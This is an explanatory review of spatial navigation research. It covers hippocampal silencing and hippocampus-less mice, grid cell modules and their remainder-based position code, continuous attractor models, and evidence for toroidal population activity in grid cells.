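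To test whether rats needed CA1 activity to choose the correct well, the researchers trained new rats. Seventeen of them, nine allocentric and eight egocentric, had a protein in their CA1 cells that quietens the cells under red light. Eleven control rats received the light but lacked the protein. When they switched on the light only in the start box, the allocentric rats chose the correct well significantly less often, and the egocentric rats were unaffected. Keeping the light on for the whole trial did not significantly worsen the allocentric rats' performance further.

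This result is strong evidence that the hippocampus helps to plan a journey to a remembered place. If the light had only confused the rats or erased their memory of the day's well, the egocentric rats should have done worse too. But in separate recordings, the light significantly quietened only a little over half of the cells, so the egocentric rats might still have made some use of those that stayed active. They also had place cells, though a smaller proportion than the allocentric rats, so finding place cells in an animal does not prove that it relies on them for the task.

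The timing of silencing matters in other tasks too. In the preprint *Hippocampal and prefrontal contributions to memory-guided navigation depend on task epoch*, mice saw a cue, waited, and then chose an arm of a T-shaped maze. Silencing either the hippocampus or the medial prefrontal cortex during the wait did not impair performance, although this kind of task is known to require both regions.

### Mice born without a hippocampus

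In the September 2026 preprint by Zheng and colleagues, mutant mice with no hippocampus learned a maze. These mice are also born without most of the neocortex, the large, layered part of the cortex. Zheng, Turan and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Without Cortex*, had already tested such mice in a branching labyrinth and in the "Manhattan Maze", whose passages the experimenters can rearrange. The mutants took about three times as long as ordinary mice to find the reward. Once they had found it, they could learn a short route in a single trial, about as well as ordinary mice.

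The mutants could learn longer routes too. A typical layout of the Manhattan Maze required nine correct turns, which ordinary mice learned in about ten round trips. The mutants also approached the best possible performance on several layouts and could solve a familiar one again two months later. After learning one maze, they solved new ones faster, whether or not the passages formed loops. Zheng and colleagues conclude in the 2026 preprint that rapid spatial learning in mice does not strictly require the hippocampus or neocortex.

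The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026) is more guarded. It reports that "some" of the mutants learned the complex maze, and that it is unclear whether typical mice use the same circuits. Zheng and colleagues point out that a few hours in a maze give the rest of the brain little time to reorganise, which is a fair argument against the idea that the mice rewired themselves during the experiment. But these mice had lacked a hippocampus since birth, so their brains could have organised themselves differently as they grew, which could not have happened in an ordinary animal that loses its hippocampus as an adult.

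The Transmitter reports that a second preprint, from an independent team, finds spatial information throughout the brains of typical mice. This suggests that regions outside the hippocampus also have information they could use to navigate. *Brainwide encoding of mixed navigational signals* (Van Beest, 2026) describes University College London recordings of 20,777 neurons across the brain, made while mice ran along a virtual corridor with sights and sounds. Many neurons responded to a mixture of position, movement, sensation and reward. Signals related to position were only modestly more common in the hippocampus than elsewhere.

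In *Spatial navigation engages a distributed neural representation*, another abstract from the university, the corridor had two halves that looked and sounded the same, so a neuron that responded only to the scenery should fire equally in both. The researchers also changed how far the mouse moved along the corridor for each turn of its running wheel, to separate position from the amount of running. Adding position to a prediction based on sensation, reward and movement significantly improved it for 23 per cent of neurons. In most brain regions, a decoder could also identify the mouse's position from neural activity more often than chance.

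These recordings show that position signals are widespread, but not where they originate. The hippocampus of an ordinary mouse might compute position and send the result to other regions. Because a corridor has only one dimension, a neuron could also distinguish its two halves by tracking the mouse's progress through a run, without anything like a map of an open space. Recording the same regions while the hippocampus is silent would help separate these possibilities.

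### Which tasks need a map?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the mutant mice learn routes. A series of nine turns can be stored as nine instructions, and according to O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, an animal can learn those without a hippocampus. Howard Eichenbaum, Caroline Stewart and Morris tested this idea in the water maze in 1990 by damaging rats' fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other parts of the brain. The rats could learn to reach the hidden platform from a fixed starting point, but many had great trouble from a new one. The egocentric rats in the Edinburgh experiment fit the same pattern.

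Even mice with intact brains don't always use a full map. In experiments by Philip Shamash and colleagues, mice memorised a series of waypoints that led to their destination (Medical Xpress, *Experiments challenge cognitive-map hypothesis in mice*, 2021). A mouse moving this way could look as though it had planned its whole journey.

Repeating a fixed list of turns can't explain why the mutants learned new mazes faster, though a general skill, such as searching more systematically, might. The 2026 preprint also reports that within a few hours, mice learned to favour the correct choice at a junction far from the reward. Simple reinforcement can pass value back from the reward to earlier choices, but it often needs many repetitions. The mutants may use what remains of their brains to build a model of the maze before they first find the reward, as ordinary mice seem to. Wijnen (2026), in *Hippocampal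 independent complex spatial learning in a large-scale maze*, also argues that rats can learn a maze without the hippocampus, based on rats that gradually learned one of 9 by 5 metres.

Tests with new goals, detours and shortcuts would show more clearly what the mutants know. Experimenters could put water in a passage that a mouse had visited but where it had never found a reward, and see whether it returned there directly once it had reason to. In a maze with loops, they could block the learned route and record whether the mouse's first choice was the shortest path still open. Success on both tests would be good evidence that the mutants had learned a graph of the maze. To test whether they had also learned distances and directions, experimenters could look for shortcuts like those in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*.

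To make these tests fair despite the mutants' poor exploration, the experimenters would need to let every mouse explore the same parts of the maze before changing the route. A mouse that has never entered a side passage can't use it as a detour, however good its memory. Silencing the hippocampus of ordinary adult mice in the same maze would show whether the mutants' success depends on having developed without one. If those adults still took the best detour at the first attempt, they would have to be using a map stored outside the hippocampus, and place cells would be a poor guide to its form.

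## How do grid cells encode position?

Place cells alone make a poor coordinate system because they remap when the animal changes rooms. In the early 2000s, May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Trondheim, Norway, looked for a steadier signal in the medial entorhinal cortex. Cells there fired at several spots in a small box, with no obvious pattern. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded from rats in a larger, circular enclosure two metres across and found that each cell's firing fields lay at the corners of equilateral triangles that covered the whole floor.

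The average distance between neighbouring fields ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells, but within one cell's grid it varied by only about 3 centimetres. In a larger enclosure, the cells had more fields at the same density. Cells close together in the brain had grids with nearly the same spacing and orientation, but their fields were in different places, so one cell's grid was a shifted copy of its neighbour's. This shift is a difference in phase, which means position within one repeat of the pattern.

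Landmarks help to fix where the grid lies on the floor. When Hafting and colleagues moved a card 90 degrees around the wall, the grids of all 24 recorded cells turned with it. Yet the grids kept the same spacing through half an hour of total darkness, although most of them blurred or slipped a little. The researchers concluded that path integration probably produces the pattern and that landmarks align it with the room. Mice may depend more on sight than the rats in that study. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* (Chen, Manson and colleagues, 2016) found that darkness significantly disrupted the grids, even in mice whose sense of direction remained largely accurate.

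### Grid modules

Early recordings, which picked up only a few grid cells in each rat, showed that grid spacing increases from the top of the medial entorhinal cortex towards the bottom, but not whether it increases smoothly or in steps. In 2012, Stensola, Stensola and colleagues recorded 968 grid cells from 15 rats, including up to 186 from one animal, and reported in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* that the spacing increases in steps. In one rat, the cells clustered around spacings of 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 centimetres. Cells with the same spacing also had similar orientations, and if their grids were slightly stretched, they were stretched in the same direction. A group of cells like this is called a grid module.

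The researchers found at most four or five modules in each rat, but they sampled only up to half of the region from top to bottom. They estimated that the whole region has fewer than ten. On average, each module's spacing was 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. This is close to the square root of 2, so the area of the repeating tile roughly doubles from one module to the next. Individual rats vary, and the ratios in the rat just described are 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51. Modules also overlap in the brain, and along some recording tracks more than a third of the sites had cells from at least two modules.

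### Working out a position from remainders

When a grid cell fires, the rat is probably in one of the cell's fields, but it could be any of them. Other cells in the same module help to narrow down the phase, which is the rat's position within one repeat of the grid. But their grids all have the same spacing, so if the rat moves exactly one grid spacing along an axis of the grid, the whole module returns to the same activity.

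Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, explain how several modules together can remove the ambiguity. In one dimension, a module's phase φ is a remainder:

φ = *x* mod λ

Here *x* is the animal's position, λ is the distance after which the module's pattern repeats (its period), and "mod" means the remainder after dividing *x* by λ.

In a simplified example, a rat runs on a track with numbered positions and has three modules, whose periods are 3, 4 and 5 steps. If each module has one cell for each phase, the rat has 12 cells. Dividing position 37 by the three periods leaves remainders of 1, 1 and 2. A remainder of 2 in the last module fits positions 2, 7, 12 and so on. Of those below 60, only 17, 37 and 57 also leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and of these only 37 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

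The full set of remainders first repeats at position 60, the smallest number that 3, 4 and 5 all divide. Twelve cells can therefore distinguish 60 positions, whereas a code using place cells with one field each would need 60 cells. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the number of distinguishable positions is the product of the periods when no two periods share a factor. A fourth module with a period of 7 would need only seven more cells and raise the number of positions to 420.

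Now the rat takes five steps forward. In the module with period 3, five steps are one cycle plus 2, so the phase goes from 1 to 3, which wraps around to 0. In the module with period 4, five steps are one cycle plus 1, so the phase goes from 1 to 2. In the module with period 5, five steps are exactly one cycle, so the phase stays at 2. The new phases are 0, 2 and 2, which are the remainders for position 42.

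| Position | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 37 + 5 = 42 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each module updates its phase without information from the others. Adding 5 to 37 in decimal notation requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, but the remainder code requires no carrying. As Fiete and colleagues point out, every module can therefore add the animal's movement to its own phase at the same time.

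The rule is also the same everywhere on the track, a property called translational symmetry. Five steps add 2, 1 and 0 to the three phases whether the rat starts from position 37 or position 10. Dorrell and Whittington compare the grid code with one whose cells each have several irregularly spaced fields. Such a code could also distinguish many positions, but the brain would have to learn, for each position, which combination of active cells represents the position one step north. A grid module can use one rule for a step north, even in a place the animal has never visited.

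Designers of artificial learners want to borrow translational symmetry from grid cells. With it, a system could learn what a movement does in one part of an environment and apply that knowledge to the rest, much as a convolutional network applies the same filter to every part of an image.

The code makes distances hard to read. Position 13 has the remainders 1, 1 and 3, which differ from those of position 37 by one step in one module, although the positions are 24 steps apart. Fiete and colleagues found that the similarity between two patterns of grid activity reflects distance only up to about the width of one firing field in the largest module. Grid cells are well suited to updating a position, but computing a long shortcut from them takes an extra step to decode the phases.

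On an open floor, each module needs two phases, one for each of two directions, so mathematicians picture its activity as lying on a torus. Fiete and colleagues expect their conclusions about range to hold there too, and the argument about updating applies without changes.

### What noise does to the code

Firing fields are wide and neurons fire irregularly, so the brain can estimate a phase only roughly, which can drastically shorten the useful range. Fiete and colleagues give an example with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres. With perfect readings, the combination of phases would not repeat for more than 23 metres. If the readings are uncertain by 1 centimetre, the rat could first mistake its position for the starting point at 108 centimetres, where the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 centimetres.

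More modules make up for this. Fiete and colleagues calculated that 12 modules, with periods from 30 to 74 centimetres and phases accurate to a fifth of a period, could cover 2 kilometres in each direction at a resolution of 6 centimetres. They estimated that this would take about 50,000 neurons, compared with some 10 billion for place cells with one field each. However, Stensola and colleagues later estimated that there are fewer than 12 modules. The range grows exponentially with the number of modules, and by the formula that Fiete and colleagues fitted to their results, eight modules would have a range of only about 40 metres. Wild rats forage over 100 metres to a kilometre. The 40-metre figure is rough because the formula assumes evenly spaced periods, unlike those in real rats, but it suggests that grid cells may not be able to cover a rat's whole territory without landmarks.

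A small error in one phase can also cause a large error in position. If the module with period 5 slips from 2 to 3 while the rat is at position 37, the code gives position 13. Such jumps can help the brain detect and correct errors if the animal stays within a small part of the range. Fiete and colleagues imagine a rat that never leaves the first 250 positions and has modules with periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22. If the rat is at position 200, a slip of one step in any module would make the code give a position beyond 6,000. The brain could then find the faulty module by leaving out one module at a time, because the other three would give a position within the rat's range only when the faulty one was left out.

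This method can't correct a mistake that all the modules share. If the rat overestimates how far it has run, every phase moves too far and the modules all indicate the same wrong position. Kiah Hardcastle and co-workers found signs of such shared errors in rodents crossing an open arena, in a study covered by the Neuroscience News article *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*. The whole grid pattern drifted as the animal spent more time and covered more distance away from the walls, and contact with a wall corrected the drift.

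### Do animals need grid cells for path integration?

The brain may not use grid cells for path integration, even though their code suits it. Dorrell and Whittington review studies in which damage to the medial entorhinal cortex made rats worse at path integration. But a lesion there destroys many other kinds of cells too. It also disrupts place cells in the hippocampus, as Clark and Nolan (2024) note in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*.

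In *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) used a more selective method. They genetically removed one type of receptor for the signalling chemical glutamate from the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but not other cells with spatial firing, there or in the hippocampus.

Medical Xpress (2017) describes a behavioural test in which mice first swam to a platform through a straight or L-shaped corridor. The experimenters then removed the corridor, and the mice had to find the platform again in a dark room with noise to mask any sounds. Normal mice did this without difficulty, but the more disrupted a mouse's grid cells were, the further it strayed from the best route. When the experimenters turned on the lights and marked the platform with a flag, all the mice did about equally well. The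 mice with disrupted grid cells could therefore swim and wanted to reach the platform. The lit test doesn't show whether they could remember where it was, because the flag made that unnecessary.

Clark and Nolan also caution that removing a receptor early in life may change the circuit in ways beyond grid firing, and that the rest of the brain may adapt. Silencing stellate cells, which probably include many grid cells, also impairs learning to navigate by visible cues, so this circuit may do more than path integration.

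Clark and Nolan avoided these problems by studying natural variation in grid cell firing instead of manipulating the brain. Nine mice ran along a virtual track and earned a reward for stopping in a particular zone. Their grid cells sometimes fired at the same points on the track in every run, and at other times fired at regular distances that had no fixed relation to the track. When a visual cue marked the reward zone, the mice did equally well in both cases. Without the cue, they did better when the grid was anchored to the track. This result is a correlation, and a mouse that lost its sense of position for some other reason might both miss the zone and lose the anchoring. But general inattention should also have made the mice do worse on trials with the cue.

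Mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease show a similar link. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease* reports that these mice have impaired grid cells and are worse at returning to a refuge in darkness. Among adults, 29 per cent of the affected mice first reached the wall at the refuge, compared with 57 per cent of healthy mice. The test used a separate group of mice without implants, so it can't link an individual animal's errors to its own grid cells.

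Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames*, recorded grid cells while mice found their way home. They trained 17 mice to leave a home base, search an arena for a lever, press it and return to the base for food, on some trials in complete darkness. The 931 grid cells had regular grids when the mice searched for scattered food, but no stable grid during the homing task, even with the lights on.

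The cells remained coordinated, as pairs that tended to fire together during foraging also did so in the dark. But the reference point for their firing changed within a trial. Firing depended mainly on where the mouse was in the arena on the way out, and mainly on how far it had come from the lever on the way back in the dark. Averaging over many trials with the lever in different places would therefore blur the shifted grids together. The direction of movement encoded by the cells also drifted, and the drift predicted the direction in which the mouse headed home.

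That prediction strengthens the case that grid cells take part in path integration. It also counts against the idea that they use one coordinate system for the whole environment. In this task, the cells provided a series of local coordinate systems, and something else would have to record how they fit together.

### New rooms and awkward spaces

When a rat enters an unfamiliar room, its grid cells form a pattern almost immediately. Hafting and colleagues found that the grids in the new room differed in orientation from those in the familiar room by an average of 21 degrees. In 2007, Marianne Fyhn and co-workers showed that the firing fields of grid cells recorded together keep their positions relative to one another between rooms, even when place cells remap completely. The whole pattern can shift and rotate, but two cells with neighbouring fields in the first room still have neighbouring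 fields in the second.

Grid modules can change independently. When Stensola and colleagues shortened one side of a box from 150 to 100 centimetres, the grids in the module with the smallest spacing hardly changed, while those in the larger modules shrank along with the box. If modules can also shift separately between rooms, place cells will receive new combinations of phases. Stensola and colleagues cite simulations in which two to four independently aligned modules were enough to produce almost complete remapping. The brain could then give each room its own set of place fields and still use the same rules to update position in all of them.

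The regular pattern depends on the kind of space and on what the animal has learned about it. Lisa Giocomo's group trained rats to expect a large food reward at one spot. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), grid cells then fired closer to that spot and the spacing around it shrank. In 2015, Julija Krupic and colleagues reported that a trapezoidal enclosure stretched the grids and made them irregular, with different patterns at the wide and narrow ends. A step of a given length may therefore change the phase by different amounts in different parts of the same enclosure.

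Walls can also break a grid into pieces. In 2009, Dori Derdikman and co-workers recorded grid cells in rats running through a hairpin maze, where parallel corridors join at alternate ends, so the rat has to zigzag. The grid pattern restarted at each turn and was similar in all corridors run in the same direction. When rats ran a similar zigzag in a box without the inner walls, the grid stayed whole. Grid cells alone would therefore give a rat in the maze little information about which corridor it was in. Its map of the maze might be closer to a labelled graph, with distances inside each corridor and links between corridors, than to a single coordinate system.

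The lattice disappears in three dimensions. Gily Ginosar and co-workers reported in 2021 that the firing fields of grid cells in flying bats kept a roughly constant distance from their nearest neighbours but did not form a repeating pattern throughout the room. In the same year, Roddy Grieves and co-workers found irregularly placed fields in rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame. The remainder code needs a repeating pattern, so the form of it that works on a flat floor can't describe position in these spaces. Translational symmetry therefore describes grid cells well in open, level enclosures, but only approximately elsewhere.

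### Sweeps ahead of the animal

Grid cells track where the animal is, but recordings from hundreds of cells at once show that their activity also represents positions ahead of the animal. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded 16 rats searching for scattered food and decoded position from the cells' activity every 10 milliseconds. The activity followed the theta rhythm, a regular wave of eight to ten cycles a second. Within a cycle, the decoded position often started near the rat and moved about 22 centimetres outwards in a straight line, roughly 24 degrees to one side of the head's direction. On the next cycle, it usually moved to the other side.

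These sweeps reached places beyond the walls where the rat had never been, so they can't all be memories of paths it had taken. Such memories could explain the forward sweeps that earlier studies had found in place cells on tracks and in mazes. A grid can supply coordinates for an unvisited place because its pattern continues beyond the explored floor, but those coordinates don't indicate what the rat would find there. Place cells swept in much the same directions about 19 milliseconds later, so the hippocampus may receive the sweeps from the grid cells.

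In each module, sweeps were about a fifth as long as the grid spacing, so at the end of a sweep, modules with different spacings represent points at different distances from the rat. This doesn't fit the simple picture in which the phases of all the modules combine at every moment to give one exact position.

In the 2025 recordings, the sweeps looked like an automatic scan. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) reported that the sweeps can also follow a target. The researchers dangled food from a fishing rod and moved it unpredictably while a rat chased it. Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* describes how the sweeps narrowed, came faster and pointed at the food. If the rat lost the food for a moment, the sweeps turned towards the food's new position before the rat's head did.

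To test whether the sweeps simply reflected the rat's preparation to turn, the researchers looked for moments when the food swung behind the rat and the head had to turn one way while the food moved the other way. The sweeps followed the food, sometimes while the rat was sitting still. The researchers also used a dead-end corridor too narrow for a rat to turn around in. Just before the rat backed out, the brain's internal direction signal rotated 180 degrees to point towards the exit. There was no moving food in the corridor, so the rat's own plan may have been enough to redirect the signal.

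Two other studies published in 2026 found goal-directed sweeps in the hippocampus, as Mesa (2026) reports in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*. In one, rats crossed a honeycomb maze in which the experimenters blocked some moves. Neil Burgess, one of the researchers, said the sweeps seemed to head for the goal even when the rat could not go that way. In the other, the usual left-right sweeps were mixed with sweeps towards places where the rats had learned to find water.

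Sweeps could add to a passive coordinate system by briefly activating the coordinates of a place that matters to the animal, even if it has only just noticed something there. But they are short, and Edvard Moser told Mesa that they are probably a mechanism for planning over short distances and that their connection to longer plans is still unknown. The recordings also don't show whether a rat needs its sweeps to catch the food. Experimenters could test this by disrupting the sweeps without disturbing the rat's estimate of its current position.

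## Why does the activity of grid cells trace out a torus?

The joint activity of a grid module depends only on the animal's phase, which is its position within the repeating grid pattern. As the animal moves along a straight track, the phase goes round like the hand of a clock. Describing the phase on a two-dimensional floor takes two such hands, and the set of all pairs of hand positions is a torus.

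### Two angles from a lattice

Take one of a cell's firing fields as the starting point. Draw an arrow *a* to a neighbouring field and an arrow *b* to the next neighbour round, 60 degrees away. Some combination of the two arrows leads to any position *x* on the floor:

*x* = *u a* + *v b*

The numbers *u* and *v* count steps along each arrow and need not be whole. Adding a whole number to either one moves the rat to the matching point in another repeat of the grid, where every cell in the module fires as before. Only the fractional parts matter, and they can be written as angles:

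θ₁ = 360° × (*u* mod 1)  θ₂ = 360° × (*v* mod 1)

If *u* is 2.25 and *v* is 0.5, the angles are 90 and 180 degrees. They are the same if *u* is 7.25 and *v* is 3.5, several repeats away.

*Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models an ideal grid cell as the sum of three plane waves, which are sets of evenly spaced ripples running in different directions. In terms of the two angles, the cell's firing rises and falls with

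cos(θ₁ − φ₁) + cos(θ₂ − φ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − φ₁ − φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the cell's own phase. The sum is greatest when both angles match that phase. The position *x* does not appear except through the angles, so two places with the same angles produce the same activity in every cell of the module.

The arrows *a* and *b* form two sides of a rhombus, which is one tile of the grid. When the rat crosses the right-hand edge of a tile, θ₁ passes 360 degrees and returns to zero, as though the rat had come back in at the left. Gluing the left edge of the rhombus to the right edge makes a tube. Gluing the top to the bottom then joins the ends of the tube to make a torus.

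Suppose that the grid spacing is 60 centimetres and the rat runs in a straight line. How soon the module's activity repeats depends on the direction:

| Direction of run, measured from *a* | Distance until the activity repeats | Laps of θ₁ | Laps of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60 cm | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 60 cm | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 104 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 19° | 159 cm | 2 | 1 |

In most directions, the two angles never return to their starting values at the same moment, so the activity repeatedly comes close to its starting pattern but never matches it exactly. A long enough run in a straight line brings the activity close to every point on the torus.

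The torus is the shape of the set of activity patterns, not a shape on the floor. Each pattern is a point in a space with one axis for every cell, so a recording of 149 cells gives points in 149 dimensions. As the rat in the example runs in a straight line across a flat floor, the point that represents the module's activity winds repeatedly around the torus. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for simulating such networks, reports that each cycle around the torus corresponds to one full step of the lattice.

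To recover an animal's route from its grid cell activity, Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, follow the activity around the torus and unroll its path onto a flat plane. With a single module and no information about where the animal was, they could reliably reconstruct short stretches of the route. They could not tell from the unrolled path which repeat of the grid the animal started in.

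Any set of perfectly shifted copies of one lattice will give a torus, however the brain produces the grid, so finding a torus while a rat forages on an open floor would reveal little about the mechanism. Finding the same torus would be more informative if the grid on the floor were distorted, or if the rat were asleep and had no changing position to encode.

### A network that holds a pattern and moves it

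The leading explanation for grid cells, the continuous attractor network, predicts a torus under those conditions. The connections in such a network allow a continuous family of stable activity patterns and pull any other pattern back towards that family.

The simplest case is a ring of neurons, each representing one direction the head can face. Every neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round, so activity gathers into a single bump. The connections are the same all the way round, so the bump is equally stable at any point on the ring. To represent position on a floor, modellers use a sheet of neurons and connect its opposite edges, so the stable states form a torus instead of a ring.

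In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) showed that such a network could track a rat's position from its velocity alone. In their model, a ring of surrounding neurons inhibits each neuron, and the whole sheet of neurons receives steady excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, the activity breaks up into many bumps in a triangular lattice. Neurons don't need to excite their neighbours for this to happen, and adding some local excitation makes no important difference.

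The activity *s* of neuron *i* obeys the rate equation

τ d*sᵢ*/d*t* + *sᵢ* = *f*( Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼ sⱼ* + *Bᵢ* )

*Wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, *Bᵢ* is the input from outside the network, and *f* turns negative totals into zero. The time constant τ, 10 milliseconds in the model, sets how quickly a neuron responds. A pattern is stable, meaning it doesn't change, when every neuron's activity equals the value on the right-hand side. With the edges joined, sliding a stable pattern across the sheet produces another stable pattern. A pattern that has been stretched or has lost a bump is not stable, and the network returns to a regular lattice within a few hundred milliseconds.

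So far the network only holds a pattern in place. To make it move, Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred direction, north, south, east or west, and changed two things:

*Wᵢⱼ* = *W*₀(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ* − *l eⱼ*)  *Bᵢ* = 1 + α *eᵢ* · *v*

Here *xᵢ* is the neuron's place on the sheet, *eᵢ* is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction, and *v* is the rat's velocity. *W*₀ is the ring of inhibition, now centred a short distance *l* (two neurons) to one side of the neuron that produces it. Each neuron therefore pushes the pattern slightly in its preferred direction. While the rat stands still, all four groups receive the same input and their pushes cancel. When the rat runs east, the east-preferring neurons receive more input and the west-preferring ones less, so the pattern slides east. The constant α sets how fast it slides for a given running speed. When the rat stops, the inputs balance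 again and the pattern stays where it is.

A single neuron fires each time one of the bumps passes over it, which happens at regular intervals as the rat crosses the floor. Burak and Fiete fed the recorded movements of a real rat into a network of 128 by 128 neurons. After 260 metres and 20 minutes, the network's estimate of position was off by less than 15 centimetres, while the grid spacing was about 48 centimetres. Adding the randomness of real spikes made the pattern drift. With about 10,000 neurons and highly irregular firing, the drift reached half a grid spacing after about 400 seconds. Larger networks drifted more slowly.

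In an older rival, the oscillatory-interference model, each cell generates its own grid by combining two rhythms. Without landmarks, the grids of independent cells should drift apart, whereas those in an attractor network should drift together. In the mice that searched for a lever in darkness, the grids shifted but pairs of cells that had fired together continued to do so, which fits the attractor model. That model also allows for distorted grids. If the activity pattern moves too slowly across the network when the rat runs north, the firing fields on the floor will stretch from north to south, but the lattice inside the network will stay regular.

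### Do the shifted connections exist?

Recordings now support the model's shifted connections. Some cells, called conjunctive grid cells, fire in a grid pattern but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the model, these cells should connect to ordinary grid cells whose fields lie a little further along in that direction.

In the recordings that revealed sweeps, Vollan and colleagues also searched 1.4 million pairs of cells for those in which one cell consistently fired within a few milliseconds after the other, a sign of a connection. They compared the grids in 85 pairs from 12 rats in which a conjunctive cell seemed to drive an ordinary grid cell. The ordinary cell's grid was shifted from the conjunctive cell's by 26 per cent of the grid spacing on average, and the direction of the shift tended to match the conjunctive cell's preferred direction (a correlation of 0.62). Cells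 that signal direction alone also seemed to drive conjunctive cells with similar preferred directions.

Dorrell and Whittington call this match a "ringing endorsement" of the attractor model, and point out that the oscillatory-interference model can't explain why conjunctive cells exist. The match is good on average, but the difference between the two directions varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 55 degrees. Vollan and colleagues also inferred the connections from spike timing, which is indirect evidence. The connections they detected were excitatory, so they support the shifted layout but not the version of the model that uses only inhibition.

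### Finding the torus in recordings

A torus has too many possible states to show up in a recording of a few dozen cells. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, used probes with hundreds of recording sites to record 7,671 cells in three rats. They identified six grid modules, two in one rat, three in another and one in the third, with between 66 and 189 grid cells in each. Their main analysis left out the conjunctive cells, because their tuning to direction adds a dimension to the activity.

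The researchers treated the firing rates at each moment as a point, which gave a cloud of points for each module. When they compressed one of these clouds into three dimensions, it looked like a ring doughnut. As the rat moved about the box, the activity moved smoothly over the doughnut's surface, and each cell fired in a single patch of it. But compression can distort a shape, so they also needed a way to measure the cloud in more dimensions.

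Persistent homology does this by counting holes. It places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. If the points lie on a circle, the balls are separate at first, then merge into a closed band with a hole in the middle, and finally fill the hole. Accidental gaps between points close almost at once, but a hole that belongs to the overall shape lasts until the balls are much larger. Researchers draw each hole's lifetime as a bar and look for the long ones. Gardner and colleagues used a closely related version, persistent cohomology.

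The long bars reveal what kind of shape the points lie on:

- A circle has one connected component and one loop.
- A sphere has one component, no loops and one cavity.
- A torus has one component, two loops (one round the ring and one round the tube) and one cavity, the hollow inside the tube.

All six modules had the four long bars of a torus while the rats foraged in a square box. These bars were longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with shuffled spike times. The two loops also gave a pair of angles for each moment, and the corresponding directions met at 60 degrees, as expected for a triangular lattice.

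The rats then ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. The grids of individual cells were visibly distorted there, but the cells' joint activity still traced out a torus. Each cell also fired at about the same place on the torus as it had in the box, with an average difference of about 32 degrees, compared with 136 degrees for randomly matched cells. In both environments, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than position in the room did for five of the six modules. The distortion therefore seems to arise in how positions on the floor map onto the torus, not in the torus itself.

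A sleeping rat is not moving through a room, so movement cannot be creating the pattern. Gardner and colleagues found a torus in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and most cells kept their places on the torus. One module seemed to lose its torus in slow-wave sleep, but the torus reappeared when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that fired in bursts. The module from the third rat showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because it had only 72 usable cells. The sleep results are the strongest part of the study, because models in which grid cells simply inherit their pattern from other spatial cells do not predict that the pattern will survive when the activity of those cells is reorganised.

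The four bars do not quite prove that the shape is a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, point out that a sphere with two circles attached, like a head with two ears, also has one component, two loops and one cavity. Their test checks whether the loops and the cavity belong together. On a torus, carrying one loop round the other sweeps out the surface that encloses the cavity, whereas the circles attached to the sphere form no part of the surface around its cavity. This stricter test also detected toroidal structure in recordings of grid cells, although it can miss real tori. In a trial with very noisy artificial data, it detected none of the tori when 150 points were sampled from the cloud, but 80 per cent of them with 250 points.

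The torus is also clearer in some modules than in others. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) scored how closely the activity of the same modules matched a torus, from zero to one. Even in the open box, the activity of the third rat's module was quite far from a torus, and a module with widely spaced fields was borderline. "Six out of six" therefore makes the data look more uniform than they are, although the general finding does not depend on these two modules, since the others scored well.

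### Running on the spot

If the torus belongs to the network, it should appear even when the animal isn't exploring two dimensions. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) tested this in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, using existing recordings of mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. They grouped the cells by correlations in their firing, without using position. In one recording, the activity of a group of 211 cells had the four bars of a torus both on the wheel and in an open box, and the cells kept the same places on the torus in both.

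A mouse on a wheel can only run forwards or backwards, but the activity of its grid cells visited all parts of the torus. A straight run does the same in the lattice example, unless it follows one of the directions in which the activity soon repeats. The torus also appeared when other mice ran along a virtual track and when the experimenters turned the display off. When the virtual scene moved only half as far for each turn of the wheel, the path on the torus became longer in 14 of 15 cell groups, which suggests that the mouse's own running drives the activity around the torus.

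The alignment between the torus and the virtual track also depended on what the mice saw. It quickly disappeared when the experimenters made the landmarks fainter, and returned to its earlier state when they restored the contrast. The torus stayed the same throughout. A given point on it could stand for different places on the track at different times, so a mouse can't tell where it is from the torus alone.

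### Tori before exploration

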